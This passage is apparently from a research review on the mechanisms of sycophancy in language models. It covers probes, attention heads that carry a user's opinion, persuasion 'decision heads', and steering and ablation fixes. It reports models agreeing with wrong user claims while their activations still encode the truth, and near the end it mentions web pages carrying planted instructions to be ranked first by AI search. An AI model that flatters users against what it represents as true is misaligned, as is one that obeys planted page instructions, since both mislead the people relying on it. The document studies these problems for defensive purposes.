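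However, showing that a model registers an error and agrees anyway requires finding the signal in cases where the model agrees. Gemma-2-2B rejected 72% of the wrong opinions, so its average response to them comes mostly from cases where it did not agree. Qwen3-8B provides better evidence. A probe trained to tell wrong from right opinions in this model could also tell false from true statements, with an AUC of 0.85. Since Qwen3-8B agreed with all the wrong opinions in the test, the probe was probably not just detecting that the model was about to disagree. The model's activations seem to have carried a signal of falsehood even as it told users they were right.

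Pandey also looked for the rise and fall that Halawi and colleagues had found. Pandey used the logit lens to compare trials where the model agreed with a wrong opinion and trials where it did not. The difference between the two groups peaked before the last layer and then shrank in Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, but it grew through the last layer in Llama-3.1-70B. Pandey reads the peak as a correct judgement that later layers override. The measure doesn't support this, because the two groups can differ even if the model never favours disagreement at any layer in the trials where it ends up agreeing, as an override would require.

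### What retraining leaves in place

If sycophancy is mostly a failure to act on an available signal, training could remove the behaviour and leave the signal intact. Pandey found several cases that fit this. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B has the same base as Llama-3.1-70B but newer post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It agreed with wrong opinions 3.5% of the time, down from 39% for the older model, but 51 of its 72 highest-ranked heads were still shared between the two tasks, compared with 57 in the older model. Removing the direction for wrong opinions raised agreement by 27 points in the newer model and 10.5 points in the older one.

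Pandey then trained two smaller models against sycophancy, using pairs of better and worse replies. Agreement with wrong opinions fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. A probe trained on users' opinions worked about as well on plain statements as it had before, with the AUC changing by less than 0.03. Training on the same prompts with the preferences shuffled changed the AUC even less.

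There is good evidence that the signal persists, but its persistence is little evidence of where training had its effect. The experiment trained only a small set of added parameters on 1,000 pairs, which would probably leave most internal structures in place whatever their function. In the larger model, the newer training also did more than hide an unchanged tendency. With the direction removed, Llama-3.3-70B agreed with about 30% of wrong opinions, still less than the 39% its predecessor agreed with when nothing was removed.

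Ying and colleagues found that post-training changes how models represent their own sycophantic answers. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to separate true from false statements of five kinds: definitions, facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and ethical judgements. A probe trained on one kind usually worked on the others. But on answers that the model had changed to please a user, these probes had an AUC of only about 0.55, so a detector trained on ordinary falsehoods would be little better than chance at catching them. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each one, including the sycophantic answers. The model therefore still represented whether those answers were true, but in a form that probes trained only on ordinary statements did not pick up.

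Probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth had an AUC of 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama, before post-training, and 0.62 in the chat version. An 8-billion-parameter Llama showed a similar drop, from 0.74 to 0.59. Ying and colleagues suggest that this shift may help to explain why post-training makes models more sycophantic, though their comparison can't show that one causes the other. When they steered the 8-billion-parameter model along the truth directions they had found, most directions specific to one kind of truth made it slightly favour correct answers, but the direction common to all kinds had the opposite effect. This supports the warning that a model doesn't necessarily use the information a probe can read.

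Pandey attributes the conflict with these results to the type of probe, arguing that probes trained on the full residual stream pick up details of one task and therefore transfer badly. But according to the appendix, Pandey's own successful probes were also trained on the full stream. The difference in what the probes had to detect seems more important. Pandey's probes read the last token of the prompt and detect whether the user's claim is false, while those of Ying and colleagues read the model's reply and detect whether the model has departed from its own earlier answer. A model could represent a user's false claim in much the same way as any other falsehood and still represent a departure from its own answer quite differently.

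## Attention heads that carry a user's opinion

The logit lens shows that Llama-3.1-8B starts to favour the user's answer about halfway through its layers, but not which components bring the opinion there. Patching single attention heads is the obvious next step, but it can wrongly implicate heads that have no specific role in sycophancy. Suppose a head only copies the letter of the selected option into the output. It copies D in the plain run and B in the hinted run, so patching its plain output into the hinted run pushes the answer back toward D. The head would score just as well in any comparison of two prompts with different answers, and removing it would damage correct answers as much as sycophantic ones.

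Chen and colleagues designed their study to separate the heads that bring in the user's opinion from the heads that retrieve an answer. In the first step, opinion registration, opinion heads write the user's opinion into the residual stream at the last token, in a form that the logit lens cannot read. In the second, answer retrieval, answer retrieval heads write one of the options into the same stream in the form the output uses, so the lens can read it.

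### Helium, hydrogen and a swap of labels

In Chen and colleagues' example, the correct answer to a science question is helium, option D, and hydrogen is option B. The model answers D to the plain prompt, but B when the user adds "I believe the answer is (B)". A third prompt contains no opinion and swaps the labels of helium and hydrogen without moving them in the list. The model answers B again, which is now correct because B is the label for helium.

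| Run | Label of helium | Label of hydrogen | User's opinion | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | D | B | None | D, helium |
| Hinted | D | B | B | B, hydrogen |
| Label-swapped | B | D | None | B, helium |

The answer changes from D to B in both the hinted and label-swapped runs, but only the hinted run contains an opinion. A head that only outputs letters should therefore matter when either run is compared with the plain run, while a head that carries the opinion should matter only in the hinted comparison. All three prompts end with the start of the model's reply, "I believe the answer is (", so the next token is the answer letter.

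The control only works if the model chooses letters by what the options say. Chen and colleagues started with 2,476 questions from 15 science, medicine and engineering subjects in MMLU, leaving out mathematics because calculation probably relies on other mechanisms. Each question had to pass four screens:

1. The model answers the plain prompt correctly.
2. When the correct option exchanges letters with a wrong one, the model prefers the new letter of the correct text. This has to hold for each of the three wrong options.
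3. When the two options exchange texts and the letters stay in place, the model again follows the correct text, for each of the three wrong options.
4. At least one wrong option, stated as the user's opinion, gets a higher logit than the correct answer.

The second and third screens remove questions where the model has memorised a letter. In Llama-3.1-8B, 32.8% of the questions that passed the first three screens also passed the fourth. If several wrong opinions worked on a question, the researchers used the one with the strongest effect. The results therefore describe questions the model knows well, each paired with the opinion most likely to mislead it. This makes the effect easier to trace but less typical of ordinary conversations.

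### The opinion arrives before the answer

Chen and colleagues copied the last token's residual stream from the plain run into each of the other two runs, one layer at a time. They measured recovery on the 0-to-1 scale introduced earlier.

In the label-swapped run of Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the last token's contents produced almost no recovery through layer 16, but recovery jumped at layer 17. Up to layer 16, the last token evidently held nothing that distinguished D from B. This agrees with the logit lens, which puts the critical layer at 16.

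In the hinted run, recovery began to rise around layer 12, a depth at which the plain run had not yet retrieved D. The patch must therefore work by removing a trace of the opinion rather than by supplying the correct answer, and the later layers then retrieve helium as usual.

The two curves also differ in shape. A patch at layer 12 removes only what the opinion has contributed by that layer, and heads in later layers can still read the opinion from the prompt and add it again. The hinted curve therefore rises over several layers as more of the opinion accumulates.

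Chen and colleagues placed the boundary for answer retrieval at the last layer where median recovery in the label-swapped run was below 0.1. This was layer 16 in Llama, 17 in Mistral-7B and 27 in Gemma-2-9B. In all three models, recovery exceeded 0.66 within the next two layers, so the boundary doesn't depend much on how one defines it.

### Two groups of heads

Next, Chen and colleagues patched the output of each head at the last token from the plain run into the hinted and label-swapped runs. Among heads after layer 16, the effects in the two comparisons were strongly correlated (0.85). These are the answer retrieval heads, and without the label-swapped run they would have looked like sycophancy heads. Research on persuasive text has found similar heads, called decision heads. Among the earlier heads, the correlation was only 0.26, and a small group had a strong effect only in the hinted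 run.

The researchers trained probes on the outputs of the ten strongest heads in each group to read the correct letter and the user's letter. Probes on the opinion heads could read the user's letter in the hinted run, but they did poorly on the correct letter there and on both letters in the plain run. Probes on the answer retrieval heads could read the correct letter in the plain run and the user's letter in the hinted run, so these later heads carry whichever answer the model is about to give.

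The screens leave only hinted prompts that the model gets wrong, so the share of sycophantic answers starts at 100%. In Llama, replacing the activations of just the four strongest opinion heads with those from the plain run reduced this share to 13.5%. Patching more heads reduced it only slightly further.

Patching requires a plain run to copy from, so it isn't a practical fix in ordinary use. Ablation is closer to one, and Chen and colleagues tested it by setting the opinion heads to zero. Removing a single head raised accuracy on the hinted prompts from zero to as much as 44% and lowered accuracy on the plain prompts by at most 6 points. They then removed heads one at a time, starting with those whose removal gave the best combined accuracy on both kinds of prompt. Removing a small set eliminated most of the sycophantic agreement and reduced plain accuracy only slightly.

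That drawback may be greater elsewhere, since the test used only questions the model could still answer when letters and texts were repeatedly swapped. All the opinions in the experiment were also wrong. A head that carries a user's wrong opinion presumably carries a correct one too, so removing it could make the model ignore users who are right. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), removing a tiny set of weights that support sycophancy also made models less responsive to corrections from reliable sources, which gives some reason to expect this.

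The opinion signal is less concentrated in Mistral and Gemma than in Llama. In Mistral, patching the ten strongest opinion heads left 18.6% of the answers sycophantic. In Gemma, patching ten heads left 23.0% sycophantic, and patching twenty left 13.1%. Ablating the best single head raised accuracy on hinted prompts to 16.0% in Mistral and 17.8% in Gemma, compared with 44% in Llama. Removing the signal from Mistral or Gemma would therefore require ablating more heads, each of which may have other functions.

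### Opinions in other forms

The user's sentence "I believe the answer is (B)" begins with the same words as the model's reply, so an induction head could match the earlier phrase and copy the letter that followed it. Chen and colleagues used repeated sequences of random tokens to test whether the opinion heads work this way. Seven heads in Llama both attended to the right position and copied the token there, but none of them was among the ten opinion heads.

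They also repeated the head-level patching with three other kinds of prompt:

- **Free-form answers.** TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, has no lettered options. The user states a plausible wrong answer taken from the model's own next-best guesses. The early heads' effects correlated at 0.85 with those in the original test.
- **Two rounds.** The model first answers correctly, then the user rejects the answer and proposes another. The correlation was 0.73.
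- **Descriptions.** The user describes the wrong answer without using any of its words, so hydrogen becomes "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars". The correlation was 0.86.

Eight of the ten strongest early heads stayed the same in each case. Mistral and Gemma also used mostly the same early heads across the three formats. The descriptions are the most informative test because no word in the opinion matches the answer, so a head that copies tokens would have nothing useful to copy.

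It is less clear whether opinion heads carry the answer itself or only a reference to it, roughly "the option the user named", which later heads look up. To test this, Chen and colleagues took pairs of unrelated TriviaQA questions, each with its own wrong opinion, and copied a head's output from one prompt into the other. An answer copied this way should become more likely even where it makes no sense, while a reference should lose most of its meaning in the new prompt. Opinion heads raised the probability of the first prompt's answer only about one-fifth as much as answer retrieval heads did.

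Chen and colleagues conclude that opinion heads mainly carry references, but the comparison is somewhat biased toward that result. Answer retrieval heads write in the output's own format, while an early head's output has to pass through many more layers before it affects the answer. An early head would therefore be expected to have a smaller effect whether or not that conclusion is correct. It would be fairer to compare each head's effect on the foreign question with its effect on its own question.

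### "Are you sure?"

Chen and colleagues also tested bare doubt, which suggests no other answer, by replying "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" to a correct first answer. In Llama, the early heads' effects correlated at only 0.27 with those for a stated opinion, and four of the top ten heads were the same. Restoring some heads' first-round output helped bring back the correct answer after bare doubt but had the opposite effect after a stated opinion. Mistral also used a largely different set of heads for bare doubt. Gemma changed its answer on only 12 questions, too few to analyse.

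Probes could decode the correct answer from several of these pushback heads in the second round. Since the user has proposed no alternative, Chen and colleagues infer that the heads suppress the model's original answer, so the model chooses another. This is plausible but not yet well established. The original answer is already in the conversation by then, so a head could encode it simply by attending to that text. A more direct test would check whether the head's output lowers the logit of the original answer's letter.

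In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) had already looked for the source of these reversals in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. Using TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, they trained probes to distinguish conversations in which the model abandoned a correct answer from those in which it did not. In Gemma, a probe on the residual stream reached 99.6% accuracy at layer 15. Among attention heads, only a few in the middle layers had a strong signal. The researchers then steered different parts of the model against the probe directions.

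| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Random direction in attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Probe direction in attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Probe direction in MLP layers | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Probe direction in the residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |

The percentages are the share of initially correct answers that became wrong after the user expressed doubt. Steering the heads reduced these reversals most in both models, but in Llama, steering in a random direction alone accounts for 9 points of the 27-point reduction. The advantage was less consistent on MMLU questions, where steering the heads reduced reversals from 52.0% to 44.4% in Gemma and from 63.9% to 58.8% in Llama. In Llama, the instruction to stay truthful worked equally well.

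The probe on Gemma's residual stream was almost perfectly accurate, yet steering along its direction did not change the model's behaviour. One possible reason is that a probe reading activations from the reply could detect an apology rather than the change of answer. In the example that Genadi and colleagues print, the reply that abandons the correct answer opens with praise for the user's question and an apology, while the other reply defends its answer. Consistent with this, the heads with the most accurate probes attended mainly to the user's doubt and the model's own apology while the model wrote its second answer.

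Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, avoided this problem by reading the activations before the second reply began. In a small pilot, a direction fitted to the data seemed to predict reversals in Qwen2.5-1.5B well, with an AUC of 0.81. On questions left out of the fitting, the best AUC was only 0.58 in Qwen and 0.55 in Llama-3.2-1B. The same method perfectly separated prompts with pushback from those without it, so it could find a strong signal where one existed.

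The signal is stronger in larger models. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) tested eight models in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* and found AUCs of 0.78 in Qwen2.5-7B, 0.72 in Qwen2.5-14B and 0.71 in Llama-3.1-8B. No model with 3 billion parameters or fewer exceeded their threshold of 0.70. Removing the direction reduced reversals in Qwen2.5-7B by 4.8 points, about a quarter of the total, but had no clear effect in Llama-3.1-8B. A search through individual heads did not reproduce the strong signal that Genadi and colleagues reported. The two designs differ in several ways, so this doesn't show that either result is wrong, but it suggests that near-perfect probes for reversals get much of their accuracy from words the model has already written.

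Even bare doubt may be too broad a category, and a mechanism traced with one phrase in one model may not explain why another model reverses its answer. Aamir and Bin Adil compared "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" with an emotional appeal from a user upset by the answer. Qwen2.5-1.5B gave in more often to the plain doubt (50% against 38%), while Llama-3.2-1B gave in more often to the emotional appeal (52% against 38%).

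### One mechanism or several

Whether sycophancy has one mechanism depends on which stage is compared. Answer retrieval heads should be involved whenever a prompt asks for an answer, so different kinds of sycophancy will share them. Before that stage, models use mostly the same heads for opinions phrased in different ways, but partly different heads when the user only expresses doubt. Claims about wider differences, such as those between agreement and flattery, rest mainly on directions in activation space, which are weaker evidence about circuits.

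In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) make the strongest case that different kinds of hint work through a shared mechanism. They tested four kinds: a user's suggested answer, a false claim about the model's earlier answer, an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, and an earlier example with the wrong label. They ranked attention heads by how many hint-induced answer switches each one could reverse, then patched the top eight together. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, this reversed 69% to 92% of the switches across the four kinds of hint, while patching eight random heads reversed at most 8%. In two models, heads chosen without using one kind of hint still reversed 60% to 98% of the switches that hint caused.

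However, this test has no equivalent of the label-swapped run. Answer retrieval heads would pass it for any hint, because restoring their plain output restores the correct letter. The location of the circuit's heads also suggests that they overlap with retrieval heads. In Tulu-3-8B, which comes from the same base model as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the heads that attend to the hinted letter start at layer 16. The main head that passes the effect on is in layer 17, where Chen and colleagues find that retrieval begins in Llama. The circuit also plays only a modest role in free-form sycophancy, whereas most of the opinion heads carried over to free-form questions.

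Gupta and colleagues also tested earlier layers, with results that are harder to explain by retrieval alone. They compared Tulu-3-8B before and after its final stage of reinforcement learning, which had increased the effect of hints. Swapping the two versions' attention patterns in layers 10 to 15 moved each version's response to suggested answers most of the way to the other's. A similar swap worked in OLMo-2-7B. Swapping also transferred much of the difference for other kinds of hint, including a long argument for a wrong option, wherever the difference was measurable. Several kinds of hint therefore seem to depend on attention in the layers where opinion registration occurs, though the experiment doesn't show that they use the same heads.

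Both groups find that post-training mostly adjusts these heads rather than creating them. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, Chen and colleagues found that seven of the ten opinion heads and nine of the ten answer retrieval heads were already among the strongest. Post-training left the average effect of the strongest retrieval heads almost unchanged, at 0.12 on the recovery scale, but more than doubled that of the strongest opinion heads, from 0.05 to 0.12. When Gupta and colleagues copied the base model's query and output weights for the heads they studied back into the trained model, its response to hints barely fell. If this result also holds for opinion heads, post-training probably strengthens them by changing the information they receive from earlier layers.

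#### Agreement and praise

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) argue that three behaviours have separate mechanisms: sycophantic agreement, where the model repeats a user's false claim, such as 18 − 12 = 5; genuine agreement, where the user's claim is correct; and exaggerated praise of the user. They computed a direction for each behaviour by subtracting the average activation without it from the average with it. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to 0.07. The direction for praise was nearly perpendicular to both throughout. Four other models showed the same pattern.

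The early overlap fits well with heads that carry an opinion whether or not it is true. The later split is harder to interpret because the researchers recorded the activations at the end of the reply, after the model had stated something false in one case and something true in the other. That difference alone could separate the activations.

Steering experiments by Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open whether the directions have separate effects. Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement to Qwen3-30B raised that behaviour by 16.6 points on average across layers, and no other behaviour changed by more than 1.0 point on average. But the unsteered model already agreed with every correct claim and almost no false ones, so a general push toward agreement would also have raised only agreement with false claims. To test genuine agreement, they steered the model away from it. A general push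 away from agreement would likewise have lowered mainly genuine agreement, because sycophantic agreement was already near zero and had almost no room to fall.

Two further results make it less likely that the model has a single direction for agreement. Steering toward sycophantic agreement still worked after the researchers had removed the directions for the other two behaviours. On TruthfulQA, steering had a small but selective effect. The unsteered model agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its outputs, and steering moved this figure between 45.3% and 52.7% while changing genuine agreement by no more than 0.2 points.

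The separation of praise from agreement is more convincing in Qwen than in Llama. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering toward praise increased praise by 38.8 points but also changed one of the two kinds of agreement by an average of 7.9 points, more than the 7.1-point effect of steering directly toward sycophantic agreement. The praise measure is also artificial, since the model had to complete the phrase "you are" and a classifier rated the adjective.

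Vennemeyer and colleagues also explain why earlier researchers could steer "sycophancy" with a single vector. A vector averaged over mixed examples overlaps with the direction of each behaviour in the mixture, so it can change several behaviours at once even if they don't share a mechanism.

#### Facts and opinions

Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) distinguish two kinds of sycophancy in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*. In factual sycophancy, the model corrects a false claim and then accepts it when the user objects. In opinion sycophancy, the model takes a neutral position on a matter of taste or judgement and then adopts the user's view. The researchers trained probes on one kind and tested them on both.

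| Measure | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on facts, AUC | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Trained on facts, tested on opinions, AUC | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Trained and tested on opinions, AUC | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Trained on opinions, tested on facts, AUC | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Cosine similarity of the two steering vectors | 0.84 | −0.11 |

Opinion and factual sycophancy look much alike in Gemma and quite different in Llama. Steering showed the same difference between the models. In Gemma, a vector made from examples of either kind changed both about equally. In Llama, the vector from opinion examples could vary opinion sycophancy by 59 points, compared with only 19 for the vector from factual examples. Using separate vectors in Llama also reduced opinion sycophancy to 7%, compared with 14% for a combined vector.

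Baez and colleagues took the activations after the model had finished its second reply, so these probes have the same weakness as those for bare doubt. A classifier given only the words of the reply did nearly as well as the probes, with AUCs of 0.97 for facts and 0.91 for opinions in Gemma, and 0.88 and 0.84 in Llama. In both cases, Gemma's printed replies include a statement that the user was right to object. The apparent unity in Gemma may therefore partly reflect a stock phrase, and Llama may word its two kinds of concession differently. Training the word-based classifier on one kind and testing it on the other would help show how much of the contrast between the models comes from wording.

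Even if two kinds of agreement do have different directions, they need not use separate heads. Pandey found that agreement on contested opinions, where no answer is factually correct, involves many of the same heads as agreement on facts, but they write in a nearly perpendicular direction. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, used system prompts to give Gemma-2-9B three agreeable personas: warm, flattering and conflict-avoiding. Probes distinguished the three perfectly from layer 14 onward. But when the researchers ablated 96 heads individually, 26 mattered more for the warm persona than for the others, and none was specific to the flattering or conflict-avoiding persona.

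## How persuasive text redirects the choice of answer

Something in a hinted run must change which option the answer retrieval heads pick up. For persuasive passages, Sun and colleagues traced this change from the words in the passage to the letter the model outputs. Their account builds on earlier work on how models answer ordinary multiple-choice questions.

### How a model picks a letter

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to work out which option is right and then output its letter. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied the second step in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind. This step can be difficult. On MMLU, the 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla chose the right letter only 26% of the time, about the rate of guessing, while the largest version reached 68%.

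Correct letter heads are attention heads that attend from the last token to the letter in front of the correct option and copy that letter into the output. Content gatherers, which sit in earlier layers, attend from the last token to the text of the correct option and give the correct letter heads the information they need about which letter to attend to.

An attention head compares a query, computed from the current token, with a key for each earlier token, and gives more attention to tokens whose keys match the query better. In Chinchilla's correct letter heads, the keys for A, B, C and D formed the four corners of a tetrahedron, and the query pointed towards the corner of the right answer. Lieberum and colleagues could reduce the queries and keys to three dimensions without harming performance. When they relabelled the options with random letters, the reduced version recovered only a third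 to a half of the effect, so the heads seem to identify an option partly by its position in the list and partly by its letter.

Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, found a similar process in three families of smaller open-weight models. They asked the same question with the correct option in different places and patched the last token's activations from one version into the other. In Olmo 7B, patching at layer 24 switched the answer, and a single attention head in that layer caused the switch. Later layers made the chosen letter more probable but did not change the choice. The MLP layers mostly raised the logits of all four letters together.

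When the options had the unusual labels Q, Z, R and X, Olmo at first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt. It switched to the correct labels only at layer 29. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that layer 24 may determine the position of the answer and layer 29 its label. In all these experiments, the model answered correctly and the prompts contained nothing intended to mislead it.

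### The heads that decide

In their main dataset, Sun and colleagues added misleading text to 489 four-option factual questions. Each question has nine short passages that argue for the same wrong option, three by logic, three by appeal to credible sources and three by emotion. The passage comes before the list of options, and a neutral sentence replaces it in the plain prompt. A system message tells the model to put factual accuracy ahead of agreeing with the user, yet the passages turned 34% of correct answers into wrong ones in Gemma-3-12B, 47% in Llama-3-8B, 54% in Qwen3-4B and 63% in OLMo-2-7B.

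To find the components responsible, the researchers patched the output of one component $c$ at a time from the plain run into the persuasive run. The restoration score is the average gain in the probability of the correct option:

$$R(c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[p_i^{\text{patched}}(\text{correct}) - p_i^{\text{persuaded}}(\text{correct})\right].$$

Most heads and MLP layers scored close to zero. In Llama-3-8B, head 24 of layer 17 scored 47.3 percentage points, and the next highest scored 12.0. The researchers call the few high-scoring heads in the middle layers "decision heads".

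When heads do the same job, patching them one at a time can understate their effect. Qwen's two decision heads restored 28 and 36 points when patched separately but 80 points when patched together.

A high score also doesn't show that a head is specific to persuasion. The experiment has no counterpart to the label-swapped run, and a further test by Sun and colleagues suggests that the decision heads have a more general role. In each pair of prompts, the first gives a short context that leaves a question open, and the second adds a piece of evidence that settles it, so the right answer changes from "cannot be determined" to a definite option. The decision heads of Llama and Gemma again had the largest effect of any head. Patching the decision head alone produced the justified change of answer in 45% of cases for Llama and 47% for Gemma. Persuasion therefore seems to work through heads that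 the model also needs to respond to good evidence.

### Four corners and a copying head

To see what head 24 writes, the researchers reduced its outputs to the directions in which they vary most. Three directions covered 84.5% of the variance, and the fourth added only 1.9%. The outputs form four clusters in these three dimensions, one for each option, at the corners of a tetrahedron. The output stays at the correct option's corner unless the passage persuades the model, in which case it jumps to the corner of the option the passage supports.

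The tetrahedron is not especially remarkable, since any four points fit in three dimensions and we would expect a head that outputs one of four options to produce four clusters. The jump is more informative, because a passage that only made the model less certain could have left the output between two corners. However, the researchers kept only examples in which the chosen option led the next one by at least 10 percentage points, which may have removed some of these cases.

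Patching gives firmer evidence that these three dimensions matter. Restoring only the part of the head's output that lies within them raised the probability of the correct option by 50.4 points, while restoring everything else lowered it by 0.4 points.

Two findings suggest that the head copies whichever option it attends to rather than weighing the options itself. The tokens of each option already carry a code for that option before the head reads them, again in four separate clusters, and the head passes this code on almost unchanged. In Llama, the cosine similarity between an option's code after the head has processed it and the matching corner was above 0.99.

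The second finding comes from patching only the head's attention pattern. The researchers restored the head's attention over the options to what it was in the plain run, but left the option tokens as they were in the persuasive run. If the head copies the option it attends to, this should be enough to restore the plain run's answer.

| Model | Decision head | Whole output restored | Only attention restored |
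|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Layer 17, head 24 | 47.3 | 42.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Layer 29, head 11 | 65.7 | 56.9 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Layer 18, head 19 | 36.4 | 27.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | Layer 24, head 31 | 36.1 | 28.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Layer 24, head 29 | 28.4 | 19.9 |

The figures are percentage-point gains in the probability of the correct option. Attention alone accounts for 89% of the effect in Llama but about 70% to 87% in the other models. The rest presumably comes from changes in what the option tokens contain, so copying describes Llama's head better than Qwen's.

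These heads also differ from Chinchilla's correct letter heads by attending mainly to the line break at the end of an option, after the model has processed the option's whole text, rather than to the letter at its start. This makes them more like the content gatherers, which Lieberum and colleagues described only briefly.

### One number for each option

If the head copies, persuasion only has to move its attention. The score that determines how much attention the last token pays to position $j$ is

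$$s_j = r_q^\top W_{QK}\, r_j ,$$

where $r_q$ is the residual stream at the last token, $r_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, and $W_{QK}$ is a matrix that combines the head's query and key weights. A softmax over these scores gives the attention weights. The matrix is large and responds to many properties of the tokens, so Sun and colleagues looked for the simplest version that would still predict where the head attends.

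They chose one direction $u_q$ for the last token and one direction $u_k$ for the tokens it attends to, both of length 1, and ignored everything outside them. This replaces $W_{QK}$ with a matrix of rank one, $u_q u_q^\top W_{QK}\, u_k u_k^\top$. Substituting it into the score gives a product of three numbers:

$$s_j \approx \left(u_q^\top r_q\right)\left(u_q^\top W_{QK}\, u_k\right)\left(u_k^\top r_j\right) = c\, f_j .$$

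The first two numbers are the same for every option, so they combine into a single scale $c$. Only the third, $f_j = u_k^\top r_j$, differs between options. This is the routing feature. The share of attention that option $j$ receives, compared with the other options, is then

$$a_j = \frac{e^{c f_j}}{\sum_k e^{c f_k}} .$$

As long as $c$ is positive, the option with the largest $f_j$ gets the most attention. A larger $c$ concentrates attention more on that option.

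An example with invented numbers shows how small a change can redirect the answer. Suppose $c$ is 2, the first of four options is correct, a passage argues for the second, and the head attends only to the options.

| | First option | Second option | Third option | Fourth option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature, plain prompt | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention, plain prompt | 81% | 11% | 4% | 4% |
| Feature, persuasive prompt | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
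| Attention, persuasive prompt | 12% | 87% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

The correct option's feature is the same in both prompts. It loses the head's attention only because the second option's feature is now larger. Halving $c$ in the plain prompt would reduce the first option's share from 81% to 55%, but that option would still lead.

The approximation is good but not exact. On questions not used to find the two directions, 75% of the approximation's top-three tokens in Llama were also among the three that the head attended to most. When its top token differed from the head's, the head usually gave that token nearly as much attention as its own top token. The fitting procedure required the last token's contribution to be positive on the training prompts, which partly guarantees the conclusion that the last token only sharpens the choice, but the contribution also stayed positive on every new prompt.

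To test whether the feature controls the answer, the researchers removed it from the head's keys at all positions, then added a chosen amount of it to one option. If this had no effect, the model would pick that option 25% of the time, because they tried each of the four options in turn. When they added eight standard deviations, Llama picked the option 56% of the time, Gemma 76%, OLMo 88% and Qwen 90%. Using random directions of the same kind instead left the rate at about 25%.

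The feature therefore affects the answer, but eight standard deviations is far more than the usual variation between options. Even then, Llama chose a different option 44% of the time, so other heads evidently also contribute to its choice.

### From the passage to the options

The routing feature belongs to the option tokens, and the passage comes before them, so some earlier head must bring information from the passage to the options. To find this head, the researchers made a second version of each passage that no longer named the wrong answer. In one passage, "Christopher Columbus was a skilled navigator" became "A person was a skilled navigator", and the rest stayed the same. Columbus remained in the list of options.

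They then patched the attention outputs at the option tokens, one layer at a time. Copying the outputs from the version without the name into the original passage restored some correct answers, and copying them the other way produced wrong ones. The effect was strongest several layers before the decision heads and much weaker in the layers just before them. The same patches changed the routing feature in the expected direction.

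Such a patch could still affect the answer by some path that avoids the decision heads. To check, the researchers held the decision heads' attention fixed while patching the earlier layers, and much of the effect on the answer disappeared. When they instead copied only the changed attention patterns into an otherwise untouched run, they reproduced much of the effect.

Chen and colleagues criticise this part of the work for narrowing the earlier stage only to a band of layers, without identifying the heads that carry the persuasive signal. Sun and colleagues partly address this in an appendix, where they select eight earlier heads in each model and patch them together at the option tokens.

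| Model | Name added: share of gap | Name removed: share of gap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 72% | 46% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12% | 63% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 66% | 55% |
| Qwen3-4B | 32% | 26% |

The gap is the difference in the correct option's probability between the passages with and without the name. Eight heads account for much of this gap in most models, but for less than a third of it in Qwen in either direction.

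Whether these heads mainly read keywords is less certain. From the text of the wrong option, they send about 40% of their attention to the passage, and 29% of that goes to the name, which makes up only 5.5% of the passage. From the end of the option, which the decision heads attend to, only 11% of the attention to the passage goes to the name, while 39% goes to punctuation. The heads could still be reading keywords there, because punctuation marks can hold a summary of the words before them, but attention weights alone can't confirm this. The sample also favours names, because the researchers kept a passage only if removing the name made the model return to the correct answer.

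Passages can still persuade the models without naming the answer, but they do so less often. In a separate experiment, the researchers replaced names with descriptions, such as "the Father of History" for Herodotus. The share of correct answers that changed to the option the passage argued for fell from 43% to 31% in Llama and from 53% to 21% in Qwen. When the rewritten passages did succeed, the same decision heads had the largest effects. Opinion heads similarly respond to an answer that the user only describes.

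### A correction and its cost

If persuasion works by moving the attention of one or two heads, a small change to those heads might prevent it. Sun and colleagues left the rest of the model as it was and added a term to each decision head's keys:

$$W_K h \;\rightarrow\; W_K h + B\left(A^\top h\right).$$

Here $h$ is the head's input vector for a token, $A^\top$ extracts two features from it, and $B$ converts them into an adjustment to the key. The researchers trained $A$ and $B$ to favour the correct option on persuasive prompts and to leave answers to plain prompts unchanged.

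They trained a separate version for a task that imitates AI search. The model picks the best of four web pages for a query, and one page contains an added instruction to rank that page first. Adding such an instruction is a crude form of generative engine optimisation, the practice of writing web content so that AI search tools favour it.

| | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-3-12B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
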